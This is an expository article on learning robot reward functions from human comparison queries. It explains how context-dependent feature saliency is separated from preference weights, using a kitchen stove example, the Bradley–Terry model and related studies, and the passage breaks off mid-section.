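# Comparison questions that separate feature saliency from preference in reward learning

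## Learning a reward from comparisons when circumstances change

In reward learning, a branch of machine learning, a robot or other AI system works out what a person wants from that person's behaviour or answers instead of from a rule written by a programmer. The answers are often comparisons, in which the system shows two situations and the person picks the better one. When circumstances change, the same person may answer differently about the same two positions of a robot arm, and it is not obvious what the system should conclude.

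*Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a robot that helps in a kitchen. While the stove is off, the robot can move its hand straight over it to reach the counter. Once the stove starts to warm, the robot should keep its hand some distance away so that the rising heat does not damage it, and even further away when the stove is on high. The person in the kitchen cares about safety just as much throughout, but has no reason to mind where the hand is while the stove is cold.

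### Features, weights and context

A reward function gives each situation a number, with higher numbers for situations the person would like better. Here, a situation is a snapshot of the robot and its surroundings, written as a list of numbers. In the simulated tabletop scenes that Forsey-Smerek and colleagues built, the list has 23 numbers: twelve for the position and orientation of the robot's hand, nine for the positions of a laptop, a stove and a person, and two for conditions such as the stove's heat or the fullness of a cup.

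Few people could write a sensible rule over 23 raw numbers, so designers usually reduce them to a few base features. A base feature measures one aspect of a situation without taking context into account. For example, stove distance is the horizontal distance from the robot's hand to the stove, capped at a maximum and rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Designers can write such features by hand, train them from data or have a language model propose them. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (Katz, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) describes hand-coding as the usual practice at the time, with comparisons used to learn how much weight a particular user puts on each feature.

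Those weights are the person's preference, in the narrow sense that matters here: how much the person cares about each feature relative to the others. The simplest reward function multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results:

$$R(s) = w_1\,\phi_1(s) + w_2\,\phi_2(s) + \dots + w_M\,\phi_M(s)$$

where $s$ is the situation, $\phi_1$ to $\phi_M$ are the features and $w_1$ to $w_M$ the weights. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, use the same form, and score a whole movement by adding up the rewards of the moments that compose it.

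Suppose the kitchen robot has two base features, stove distance and nearness to the counter, and the person cares twice as much about the stove as about getting to the counter. In situation A the hand is passing low over the edge of the stove and has almost arrived. In situation B it is taking the long way round. With invented but plausible values, the sums come out like this:

| Situation | Stove distance (weight 2) | Nearness to counter (weight 1) | Reward |
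|---|---|---|---|
| A: over the stove | 0.2 | 0.9 | 2 × 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.3 |
| B: the long way round | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 × 0.8 + 0.4 = 2.0 |

B gets the higher reward, which is right if the stove is hot. Switching the stove off changes neither distance, so the rewards stay the same and a robot that follows this rule still detours around a cold stove. The person would pick A, since it is closer to the counter and nothing else matters when the stove is off.

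The rule does not account for context, meaning the parts of the situation that change how much a feature matters. The stove's heat, for example, is context for stove distance. Saliency is how much a feature matters in a given context, so the saliency of stove distance is close to zero when the stove is off and high when it is on full. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues give several more pairs of context and feature. The fuller a cup is, the more its distance from a laptop matters. Distance to a bystander matters more when the utensil is sharp than when it is blunt. A person may also want the robot to carry a heavy block lower over the table than a light one.

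Their central claim is that context changes the saliency of features but not the preference weights. Someone who prioritizes speed and someone who prioritizes safety will agree that distance to a cold stove doesn't matter, but they would trade distance against speed differently once the stove is on. Their support for this claim is a hypothesis from cognitive science that people build up value in layers from features whose importance shifts with context.

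This modelling assumption will not fit every case. A person with a screaming child in the next room might accept more risk to the robot's hand, and it seems more natural to say that the trade-off itself has changed. *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, Bıyık's overview of his group's work at the University of Southern California, describes preferences as shifting over time as people interact with the world and with the AI system. The assumption looks safest for physical conditions like heat, weight and sharpness, which Forsey-Smerek and colleagues chose.

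### Asking which situation the person prefers

A robot rarely has the weights in advance. To find them, it can ask a person which of two situations they prefer overall, a question called the reward preference query. Some researchers, such as Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, show the person two snapshots. Others show two complete movements. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024), for example, uses queries in which the person chooses between trajectory A and trajectory B. Either way, the person does not have to operate the robot, and Bıyık notes that choosing between two movements is often easier than guiding the arm through one.

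In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used this method to teach software agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. They showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and trained the agents' reward function on the choices. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did, and in some domains they found it easier to compare two clips than to score one.

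People do not answer such questions with perfect consistency, least of all when the two options are nearly as good as each other. The standard way to allow for this is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It is a formula for the probability of choosing one option over another from the difference of their scores:

$$P(B \succ A) = \frac{e^{R(B)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(B) - R(A))}}$$

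In the hot kitchen the rewards were 2.0 and 1.3, a gap of 0.7, so the probability that the person picks B is 1/(1 + e^−0.7), or about 67%. With no gap it would be 50%, and with a gap of 3 it would be about 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates who will win.

The model uses only the difference between the two rewards, so adding the same amount to both changes nothing. Larger weights describe a person who answers more consistently, whatever that person's priorities are. If every weight in the example were ten times larger, the ratio between them would be the same, but the reward gap would be 7 and the person would pick B 99.9% of the time. Researchers often add a separate multiplier for consistency. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues set it to 20 for their simulated people, so a reward gap of just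 0.1 gives the better option an 88% chance of being chosen. In the formula, the chance of a mistake shrinks towards zero as the gap grows, but tired or distracted people make mistakes even when the gap is large. Christiano and colleagues therefore also assumed that one answer in ten is random.

Many versions of the query also accept the answer that the two situations are equal in the respect asked about. A program can record this equivalence answer as a label halfway between "A" and "B", so that the formula fits best when the two rewards are the same.

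Maximum likelihood fitting finds the weights that make the person's answers, taken together, most probable under the formula. In practice, a program minimises the cross-entropy, which is the sum of the negative logarithms of the individual answers' probabilities and is lowest at the same weights.

### Why answers are scarce

A single comparison narrows the possible weights very little. Suppose situation B scores 0.6 higher than A on stove distance and 0.5 lower on nearness to the counter. If the person picks B and the robot takes the answer at face value, it learns only that 0.6 times the stove weight exceeds 0.5 times the counter weight, so the stove weight is more than about 0.83 times the counter weight. The true ratio of stove weight to counter weight in the example is 2, but a ratio of 1 or 50 would have produced the same choice. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for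 Reward Learning* (2020) states that a pairwise comparison provides one bit of information and describes learning from such comparisons as not very data-efficient for that reason.

Computing time is a smaller concern than the time people spend answering questions. In their user study, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues trained four small models on a laptop in about a minute. The contractors hired by Christiano and colleagues took an average of three to five seconds per question, but each task required several hundred to several thousand comparisons, or between 30 minutes and 5 hours of work. Those tasks were harder than keeping away from a stove, but the contractors were paid to answer. The owner of a household robot would presumably give up much sooner, and Bıyık says that for a method to be useful in robotics, users should not have to give thousands of answers to teach one task.

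One remedy is to choose better questions. At each step, the robot can pick the pair whose answer it expects to most reduce its uncertainty about the weights. Bıyık reports that his group's version improved data efficiency tenfold over existing methods at the time. But even if the robot chose its questions about a hot kitchen well, it has to start asking again if it treats a cold kitchen as a new problem.

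### The usual treatments of a changing context

The simplest way to deal with context is to give each context its own reward function. A robot that has learned to ignore the stove then learns a new reward from scratch when the stove gets hot. The number of rewards to learn multiplies with each feature that defines the context. For their illustrations, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues divided stove heat into eight levels and the sharpness of a utensil into four, which makes 32 combinations. At ten comparisons each, a person would answer 320 questions, and would have to answer them all again after deciding that speed matters more than they had thought. Neighbouring levels of heat could share a reward, which would reduce the number of questions. Early work on learning several tasks at once similarly sorted people's demonstrations into clusters and learned one reward per cluster, but what the robot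 learned from one cluster did not help it in another.

The other common treatment is to train one representation on many tasks, aiming to capture the effects of context. A neural network turns the raw situation into a handful of numbers, which all the tasks share but each task weights differently. Training on different tasks encourages the network to keep information that is useful across all of them, which may include how heat changes the importance of stove distance. A new task can then start from the shared numbers and should need fewer answers. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* describes a similar approach with people in place of tasks. A model learns general reward features from many raters, then represents each individual by a weighted sum of those features. The paper's error bound depends on the number of raters as well as the number of training examples,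 so collecting more examples from the same raters may not be enough.

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues object that such a network learns about context only implicitly. Every answer it trains on is an overall preference, so it has to separate the effect of the stove's heat from everything else that influenced the choice. That tends to take a lot of data and a variety of training tasks. It is also hard to inspect the finished network to check what it has learned about the stove. They indirectly concede an advantage of the shared network when they list the limits of their own method, which depends on base features that a person can understand. A shared network doesn't need anyone to name the relevant features beforehand.

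A few earlier methods represent context explicitly. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues mention one that treats context as a switch, making a feature either relevant or irrelevant. A switch can represent a stove that is on or off, but not one that is merely warm. Other methods make the reward depend on features and context together, but they need someone to describe or label the current context.

### The proposal to learn saliency separately

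Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, all at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, propose learning the effect of context separately for each base feature and then reusing it. Their robot first asks contextual feature queries, each of which asks the person in which of two situations a particular feature is better respected. From the answers it learns a calibrated feature, a version of the base feature that takes context into account, without being told which parts of the situation make up that context. It then asks ordinary reward preference queries to find the weights on the calibrated features. If the person's priorities change later, the robot has to relearn the weights but can keep what it has learned about hot and cold stoves. They posted the work as a preprint on 17 June 2025 and revised it two days later. The paper then went to HRI, the International Conference on Human-Robot Interaction,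 under a new title, "Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features"; HRI's *Schedule* lists it in a session on learning and adaptation in Edinburgh on 18 March 2026.

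## Why an ordinary preference answer mixes saliency with preference

The kitchen robot's reward function gave stove distance a fixed weight, so the robot detoured around a cold stove. The simplest repair is to multiply each feature by its saliency as well as its weight:

$$R(s) = w_1\,\sigma_1(c)\,\phi_1(s) + \dots + w_M\,\sigma_M(c)\,\phi_M(s)$$

Here $c$ is the context and $\sigma_i(c)$ is the saliency of feature $i$ in that context. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a person's choice between A and B depends only on the gap between the two rewards. If the stove is equally hot in both situations, the gap is:

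$$R(A) - R(B) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i\,\sigma_i(c)\,\big[\phi_i(A) - \phi_i(B)\big]$$

The weight and the saliency appear only as a product. If one doubles and the other halves, every term in the sum stays the same, and so does the probability of every answer. Statisticians call this a failure of identifiability, because two different settings of the model predict exactly the same data and no amount of that data can show which is right.

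### A warm stove and a hot one

Suppose Ana and Ben each own a kitchen robot. Feature 1 is the distance of the robot's hand from the stove, and feature 2 is the hand's nearness to the counter. Situation A scores 0.8 on feature 1 and 0.2 on feature 2, so the hand is well away from the stove but still far from the counter. Situation B scores 0.3 and 0.9. Both owners give nearness to the counter a weight of 1, and its saliency is always 1.

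Ana gives stove distance a weight of 1 and minds a warm stove as much as a hot one. Ben gives it a weight of 2, but a warm stove matters only half as much to him as a hot one.

| | Stove weight × saliency | Reward gap, A minus B | Chance of picking A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, warm stove | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2 | 45% |
| Ben, warm stove | 2 × 0.5 = 1 | 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2 | 45% |
| Ana, hot stove | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2 | 45% |
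| Ben, hot stove | 2 × 1 = 2 | 1.0 − 0.7 = 0.3 | 57% |

When the stove is warm, Ana and Ben give the same answer for every pair of situations. A robot that has only asked about warm stoves has no evidence that their answers will differ when the stove is hot. If it uses the product it learned from warm stoves for hot ones too, it will choose correctly for Ana but pick the wrong situation for Ben.

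The difference between 45% and 57% looks small because these two are not very consistent. With the consistency multiplier of 20 that Forsey-Smerek and colleagues gave their simulated people, Ben would pick A about 2% of the time at a warm stove and more than 99% of the time at a hot one. The multiplier is also a factor in every product. Their learning procedure treats it as unknown and sets it to 1, so the learned weights include its effect.

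Multiplying by a saliency number is a simplification, because heat can change the shape of a calibrated feature in ways that no single multiplier of the base feature reproduces. In Forsey-Smerek and colleagues' rule for simulated people, when the stove is on full heat, every distance below about 0.73 scores 0, and the score then climbs to 1 at the maximum distance. At half heat, the score climbs between distances of about 0.58 and 0.87.

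The simple product also fails when a question compares a cold stove with a hot one. A cold stove has a saliency of zero, and touching a hot stove means a distance of zero, so both contribute nothing to the reward. The simulated rule avoids this by giving a cold stove the full score of 1 wherever the hand is. But the ambiguity remains with any such rule, because the reward contains only the weight times the reshaped feature. Doubling the weight while halving the variation in the reshaped feature would leave every reward gap unchanged.

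### What answers from several contexts add

The argument so far holds within one context. A robot that can question Ben at both temperatures can learn more. Suppose it shows him two situations equally near the counter, with stove distances of 0.8 and 0.3. With the stove warm, the reward gap is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and Ben picks the position farther from the stove 62% of the time. With the stove hot, the gap is 2 × 1 × 0.5 = 1, and he picks it 73% of the time. The robot can use the Bradley–Terry formula to calculate the gaps from these percentages and find that the hot gap is twice the warm one. Ben's weight cancels out of that ratio, so a warm stove must be half as salient to him as a hot one.

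Repeating this at other temperatures gives the shape of the saliency up to a constant, which is set by convention. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues rescale each learned calibrated feature to run from 0 to 1, and the weight absorbs the remaining scale.

The calculation assumes that saliency is never negative, and that Ben's weight and the care he takes in answering are the same at both temperatures. If a hot stove makes him answer more carefully, all his reward gaps will appear to grow, including those for features that heat does not affect. The robot could check for this by asking about nearness to the counter.

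With answers from several contexts, the obstacle is the number of answers the robot needs. To tell 62% from 73% by repeating one question, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, it would need roughly 290 answers at each temperature, which is too many to ask of anyone. A well-designed robot would need fewer because it would vary its questions, and fewer still if the person answered more consistently. But heat is only one part of the context. In a real kitchen, an overall answer also depends on the cup, the laptop and whoever is standing nearby.

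More answers do not help if Ben's weight on stove distance is zero. He then picks each of the two positions 50% of the time at every temperature, so his answers fit any saliency. This case is not rare in the simulations of Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, who drew each weight from −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. Any given feature has a weight of zero in 25 of the 125 combinations for three features. If a person like that later began to care about the robot's hand, the robot would have to learn about heat from scratch. Likewise, the robot cannot learn how much anyone cares about stove distance in a kitchen where the stove is always off.

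### When the product is enough

If Ben is the robot's only owner and his priorities never change, the robot doesn't need to separate saliency from preference. It can store their products, 1 for a warm stove and 2 for a hot one, and predict his choices as well as if it knew the factors.

Separating the factors is useful when Ben's priorities change. Suppose he buys a heat-resistant hand for the robot, and his weight on stove distance falls from 2 to 0.5. The products are now 0.25 for a warm stove and 0.5 for a hot one. A robot that learns each temperature separately has to relearn both numbers. A robot that has learned that a warm stove is half as salient as a hot one can relearn one number and calculate the other, even without knowing the constant.

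Applying what the robot learned from Ben to another person is riskier. It works only if the other person's saliency has the same shape as Ben's, and Ana's does not. People who all ignore a cold stove may still differ in how much attention they pay to a lukewarm one.

### Whether context leaves the weights alone

All of this reuse assumes that context doesn't change the weights. That assumption places almost no constraint on one person's overall answers. Suppose Ben is the person with a screaming child in the next room, the stove is hot, and the child's medicine is on the counter. His weight on nearness to the counter rises from 1 to 3, the reward gap becomes 1.0 − 2.1 = −1.1, and his chance of picking A falls from 57% to 25%. One could equally say that his weight is still 1 and the emergency has tripled the saliency of nearness. Both descriptions give the same predictions, because any non-zero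 weight that varies with context can be rewritten as a fixed weight times a varying saliency.

The choice of description matters once the robot reuses it. If the robot attributes Ben's reaction to saliency and applies it to Ana, who keeps her priorities in an emergency, it will rush across her hot stove. It will make the same mistake with Ben if speed doesn't help in his next emergency.

Some preference reversals do not fit the scheme, even for one person. If a pan catches fire, Ben wants the robot's hand at the stove to turn off the burner. A fixed positive weight multiplied by a saliency that is never negative cannot produce a preference for being closer. A calibrated feature could, by giving short distances a high score when there is a fire, but it would then encode a change of goal as well as how much stove distance matters.

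#### The evidence from cognitive science

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues support their assumption by citing *The hierarchical construction of value* (O'Doherty, Rutishauser and Iigaya, 2021), a review which argues that people work out an option's value when they decide. In this account, the brain represents the option's features at several levels of abstraction and combines them "in a weighted fashion" into one judgement. This fits a reward function built in layers, but it gives much weaker support to the idea that the weights stay fixed. In a weighted sum, a feature's importance is its weight, so if importance shifts with context, the weights themselves could be shifting.

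Later experiments come closer to the proposed structure. In *The neural computations underlying context dependent attribute-based valuation of complex stimuli*, 95 people online and 35 in a brain scanner rated 75 items of clothing under three different goals. The ratings changed with the goal, and so did how much individual attributes contributed to them. In the scans, the researchers found the plain levels of attributes in visual areas, context-dependent values of single attributes in one part of the prefrontal cortex, and the overall value in another. Fransen's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Neural Dynamics of Adaptive Value Computation in the Human Brain*, supervised by O'Doherty and Rutishauser, describes the same sequence.

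That sequence looks a lot like base features, calibrated features and a reward. But the context in the clothing experiment was a goal that the experimenters assigned. Someone who switches goals has arguably switched preferences, in which case the same brain activity would be evidence that preferences change with context. The experiment supports the idea that the brain computes a separate, context-adjusted value for each attribute, but it doesn't settle whether the adjustment is part of saliency or preference.

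In *Context-dependent feature modulation shapes human decision policies in approach–avoidance conflicts*, Golowin, Duncan and colleagues (2026) measured how such contributions change in a survival game. On each turn, 29 participants chose whether to forage for food and risk meeting a predator, or to wait and lose a little energy. In half of the game's forests, the best strategy was to favour the weather that brought more food and more predators, and in the other half it was to avoid that weather.

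In the forests that called for avoidance, the probability of food had less influence on people's choices. Its coefficient, 0.93 overall, changed by −0.20 (95% interval −0.34 to −0.07). The coefficient for predator risk did not reliably change (−0.02, interval −0.15 to 0.12). So context altered the trade-off between food and danger mainly by reducing the weight people gave to food.

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues would predict this selective change. The participants wanted to survive in both kinds of forest, but food was a less reliable guide to survival in the second kind, which suggests a change in saliency. However, the coefficient Golowin and colleagues fitted, like any coefficient fitted to overall choices, is a product of weight and saliency, so the same numbers are also consistent with a change in people's appetite for risk. The sample was also small, and the predators were represented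 by red frames on a screen.

#### Features whose effects interact

A reward function can be wrong because it adds up features. Suppose a robot is carrying a full cup of coffee. Tilting the cup does little harm over the sink and a lot of harm over a laptop, so the harm depends on the combination of tilt and distance to the laptop. Calibrated features can represent some of this, because each one takes the whole situation as input. The tilt feature could depend on laptop distance, or the distance feature could depend on tilt.

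This mixing causes problems when preferences change. If the laptop is old and its owner stops caring about it, the weight on laptop distance drops to zero. But if the tilt feature includes part of the penalty for spills, the robot will still keep the cup upright near the laptop. It then has to relearn the feature as well as the weight, which learning them separately was meant to avoid.

People may not always value things by adding up their attributes. In *A Preferential Role for Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, Pelletier, Aridan and colleagues (2021) distinguish between valuing an object by summing the values of its attributes and valuing it as a whole, based on how those attributes are configured. When people value an object as a whole, a single feature may not have a well-defined weight. This seems less of a problem for a feature like a robot's distance to a stove than for one like the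 arrangement of a room.

### Features that stand out in a pair

Saliency has another meaning in research on comparisons. In Bower and Balzano (2020), in *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features*, a feature is salient if it stands out between the two items that a person is comparing. The context here is the pair itself. Their hypothesis, which they take from social science, is that people who see two items in isolation judge them on the few features that stand out and ignore the rest. Their model is the Bradley–Terry formula with the other features left out:

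$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-g_{ij}}}, \qquad g_{ij} = \sum_{k \in \tau(i,j)} w_k\,\big[\phi_k(i) - \phi_k(j)\big]$$

The selection function $\tau(i,j)$ lists the features that stand out between items $i$ and $j$. Bower and Balzano propose the top-$t$ rule, which selects the $t$ features that differ most between the two items. They assume that the person's true ranking uses all the features, and that leaving some out distorts the answers to individual questions.

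The distortion can make preferences circular. This can happen with three items and three features, all with a weight of 1, when a person compares each pair using only the feature with the largest difference.

| Item | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Y | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Z | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

X and Y differ most on feature 1, where X leads by 2, so the person picks X 88% of the time. Y and Z differ most on feature 2, and the person picks Y 88% of the time. Z and X differ most on feature 3, and the person picks Z 88% of the time. The items are tied when all three features are counted. Raising X's third feature from 0 to 0.3 would make X the best overall, but the person would still pick Z over X 85% of the time.

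No reward function can produce this circle, because if X's reward is higher than Y's and Y's is higher than Z's, X's must be higher than Z's. When the ordinary formula is fitted to equal numbers of answers about each pair, it gives all three items the same reward and treats the person as choosing at random. More data doesn't fix this sort of error. Bower and Balzano simulated people who used one feature per comparison to choose among 100 items with ten features, and the ordinary model's estimate of the weights did not improve with more comparisons.

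A robot should act on the saliency of a hot stove, which makes distance more important, but correct for the saliency of a feature that happens to stand out between two snapshots, which is an artefact of the question. Ana's choice between A and B shows how this artefact can mislead the robot. The situations differ by 0.7 on nearness to the counter and by 0.5 on stove distance. If she judges them only on the larger difference, she picks A 33% of the time instead of 45%. A robot that knows her counter weight and assumes she considered both features will conclude that the stove doesn't matter to her at all.

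How often people behave like this is less clear. Bower and Balzano tested the model on judgements of how compact American legislative districts are. In one set of three districts, people judged A more compact than B 100% of the time and B more compact than C 67% of the time, but A more compact than C only 70% of the time. If each district had one fixed score, people would have chosen A over C at least as often as they chose A over B. Of 48 sets of three districts, 17 showed an inconsistency of this kind, but none formed a cycle in which A usually beats B, B beats C and C beats A. On six of seven test sets, rankings from the salient feature model agreed with people's own rankings better than those from the ordinary formula. On comparisons of shoes, the two models predicted people's choices about equally well.

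The model also assumes that the selection function is known in advance, and Bower and Balzano leave learning it to future work. They prove that, given the function, the weights are identifiable only if the differences between items, counting just the selected features, span the feature space. So the weight of a feature that never stands out cannot be learned. The weight of one that seldom stands out takes many comparisons to learn. Without the function, a robot cannot easily tell whether someone ignored a feature because it didn't stand out or because they don't care about it. Demonstrations are ambiguous in a similar way, since people may under-emphasise a feature because of cognitive load or physical difficulty, as Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) point out in *Robots That Know What to Ask*.

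## The question that asks about one feature at a time

Ben's overall choice between two positions of the robot's hand depends on how hot the stove is and on how much he cares about it. The contextual feature query is meant to capture the effect of the heat separately from how much he cares. The robot shows a person two situations, names one base feature, and asks in which situation the robot respects that feature better, given the context. The person can pick the first, pick the second, or say that they are equal.

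In their user study, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues asked participants in which state the robot would "better respect the feature of stove distance given its context". Participants could press "Select State 1", "Select State 2" or "States are equal". Before answering, they could view each scene from different angles and switch between the two.

In Ben's hot stove example, the hand is at distance 0.8 from the stove in situation A and 0.3 in situation B, where it is nearer the counter. Ben leans towards A when asked which he prefers. After he buys the heat-resistant hand and his weight on stove distance drops to 0.5, he leans towards B. But if he is asked which situation respects stove distance better, he should say A both before and after the purchase.

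The answer still depends on a personal standard. "Respecting" a distance could mean keeping it large or keeping it small, and the person decides which. In the simulated rules, the robot respects stove distance by staying away from the stove, but respects table distance by carrying a heavy block low. People also differ about how much distance is enough. One participant in the user study wanted the hand kept away from the space directly above the stove even when the stove was off. The only thing the person doesn't have to consider is how this standard ranks against everything else they care about.

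### Four pairs at the stove

The simulated people of Forsey-Smerek and colleagues answer questions about stove distance using a formula. If $\phi$ is the distance, from 0 to 1, and $c$ is the heat, from 0 (off) to 1 (full), the score is:

$$f(\phi, c) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c = 0 \\ \min\big(\max\big((\phi+1)^2 + 2(c-1)^2 - 3,\; 0\big),\; 1\big) & \text{if } c > 0 \end{cases}$$

A score of 1 means that the robot fully respects the feature, and 0 means that it doesn't respect it at all. At distance 0.8 and half heat, for example, the formula gives 3.24 + 0.5 − 3 = 0.74. These four pairs show what a robot can learn from the answers, leaving aside occasional mistakes:

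| What differs | Situation 1 | Situation 2 | Scores | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | distance 0.8, heat 0.5 | distance 0.8, heat 1 | 0.74 and 0.24 | Situation 1 |
| Distance, at full heat | distance 0.8, heat 1 | distance 1, heat 1 | 0.24 and 1 | Situation 2 |
| Distance, with the stove off | distance 0.1, heat 0 | distance 0.9, heat 0 | 1 and 1 | Equal |
| Heat and distance | distance 0.1, heat 0 | distance 0.9, heat 1 | 1 and 0.61 | Situation 1 |

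When only the heat differs, the base feature is 0.8 in both situations, so it cannot explain why the person prefers one of them. The robot infers from this that heat is part of the context for stove distance, but it does not learn whether moving the hand would help.

When only the distance differs and the stove is on full, the answer matches the base feature, which is also higher for the farther position. The new information is that 0.8 is not far enough. At half heat, the person would call distances of 0.9 and 1 equal, because both score 1.

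The two positions have very different values of the base feature, but with the stove off, the person says they are equal. The robot learns that distance doesn't matter when the stove is off, at least between these two positions.

In the pair that differs in both heat and distance, the state with the nearer hand respects the feature better, which directly contradicts the base feature. The pair also lets the robot weigh heat against distance, because it shows that turning the stove off makes up for moving the hand from 0.9 to 0.1.

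### Where the isolation comes from

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues drew the two situations in each comparison at random, rather than isolating a feature by showing situations that match in every other respect. In the scenes where the robot carries a block, a random pair can differ simultaneously in the hand's height, its distances to the stove and the laptop, the stove's heat and the block's weight. The person has to disregard most of these differences because the question is about only one feature.

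In the user study, participants saw the same hundred pairs when they taught the robot about stove distance as when they taught it about distance to a person. The on-screen question differed, as did the instructions, which named the part of the context to think about (the stove's heat or the utensil's sharpness). The researchers also made the scenes easier to read by colouring the utensils differently and hiding a laptop that was irrelevant to both features.

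#### When attention slips

If a question relies on its wording to isolate one feature, the isolation fails when a person's attention drifts to something else in the picture. Suppose Ana tries to judge stove distance but unwittingly adds 0.3 times the score for laptop distance. The first situation scores 0.74 for the stove and 0.2 for the laptop, and the second scores 0.61 and 0.9. The first is better for the stove, but Ana picks the second because her totals are 0.80 and 0.88.

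Asking more questions doesn't correct this if Ana does it consistently. The robot doesn't know beforehand which parts of the situation are context, so it can't distinguish her lapse from a real effect of the laptop on how much stove distance matters. Like the tilt feature that included part of the penalty for spills, the laptop would keep some influence even if its own weight dropped to zero.

#### Holding the other features constant

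In a controlled pair, the hand, the block and the laptop stay where they are and only the heat changes. Ana's extra 0.3 times the laptop score is then the same on both sides and cancels out.

A controlled pair also reduces the need for the special wording. If the situations differ only in how well the robot respects stove distance, the reward gap is the weight on that feature times the difference in its calibrated value. Anyone with a positive weight would therefore answer "which do you prefer?" and the contextual feature query the same way. But a person with a weight of zero would call every such pair equal if asked for a preference, and could still say which situation respects the distance better. The answers could also differ for someone waiting for dinner, who might prefer the hot stove for reasons unrelated to the robot's hand.

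The main drawback of controlled pairs is that someone has to know which parts of the situation to vary, a requirement the proposal was meant to avoid. Controlled pairs also provide no evidence about anything they hold constant. If the block weighs the same in both situations of every pair, the robot could add any bonus for heavy blocks to its stove feature without contradicting any of the answers. With random pairs, the block's weight varies and the person ignores it, so the robot can learn that weight is irrelevant.

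Pairs that differ only in heat also soon become uninformative, because under the simulated rule the answer is always the cooler stove or "equal". A better design would vary heat and distance together and hold the other features constant.

#### What random pairs miss

Random pairs are easy to produce but waste some of the person's answers. If distances and heats were spread evenly over their ranges, about 30% of random pairs would tie under the stove formula. In nearly 90% of those ties, both situations would score 0.

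Random draws can also miss the cases that matter most. In the simulations, heat could take any value between 0 and 1, so it was almost never exactly 0, and the simulated people had practically no chance to say that distance is irrelevant when the stove is off. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues report that the learned features did not capture this irrelevance, which they attribute to random sampling. The formula makes the problem worse because its score jumps at zero heat. At a distance of 0.1, the score is 1 with the stove off but 0.17 at a heat of 0.01, so a robot that extrapolates from barely warm stoves will be wrong about stoves that are off.

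They did not see the same failure in the user study, where one of the eight heat levels was off. If all levels were equally likely, the stove would be off in both situations in one or two of every hundred pairs, and in only one of the situations in about 22. Those mixed pairs also help, because the robot can learn from them that a hand near a cold stove is at least as good as a hand far from a hot one.

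For future work, they suggest choosing questions actively or gathering many answers within a single important context. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, offer a compromise between random and controlled pairs. Their robot subtracts a penalty from the expected information in each question, and one of their penalties favours pairs that differ mainly in one feature. This penalty is a constant, minus the largest difference between the two options on any feature, plus the second largest. A pair with differences of 0.7 and 0.1 therefore has a lower penalty than one with 0.7 and 0.5. They thought such pairs might be easier to interpret, but tried this penalty only on simulated people, to test when a robot should stop asking. Their robot still asked for overall preferences, so the answers depended on the weights. It seems sensible to try combining this penalty with the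 contextual feature query, plus some random pairs to establish what is irrelevant.

### What the answer "equal" adds

Suppose the robot asks about a cold stove and the person has to pick one of the two positions. If they choose at random, a single answer is useless, and the robot has to ask many times to notice that the choices are evenly split. Distinguishing an even split from a 60% tendency would take roughly 190 answers, at the same error rates as for Ben's warm and hot stoves. The person might instead always pick the farther position out of habit, which would teach the robot that distance matters at a cold stove. One "equal" answer avoids both problems. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues call these answers crucial for finding the parts of a situation that should have no effect.

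*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) makes a similar argument about overall preferences. Forced choices hide whether a person is indifferent or torn. If the person resolves this indecision in a way that the learner's model doesn't account for, the learner can misjudge their priorities. People should be torn less often when the question is about one feature, because they have nothing to trade off.

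An answer of "equal" can still mean more than one thing. At full heat, distances of 0.1 and 0.6 both score 0 because both are far too close, so a simulated person calls them equal. The simulated person also calls 0.1 and 0.9 equal at a cold stove, where there is nothing to avoid. The robot can tell these cases apart by comparing a cold stove with a hot one, but not from either answer alone. A real person might well say that 0.6 is better than 0.1 at a hot stove, which would teach the robot something useful. Under the simulated rule, a robot that cannot get farther away than 0.7 has no reason to prefer 0.7 to touching the stove.

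#### Evidence on offering the option

Bıyık and colleagues added an "About Equal" option to ordinary preference queries and found that it consistently reduced the number of wrong answers. They tested it in four simulated tasks: controlling an abstract dynamical system, driving a car, tossing an object into baskets, and reaching among obstacles with a robot arm. The respondents were also simulated, but the paper's human participants had to choose one of the two options.

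The reduction follows almost directly from how the simulated people answered. Their model extends the Bradley–Terry formula with a minimum perceivable difference, $\delta$:

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\delta + R(B) - R(A)}}, \qquad P(\text{equal}) = \big(e^{2\delta} - 1\big)\,P(A)\,P(B)$$

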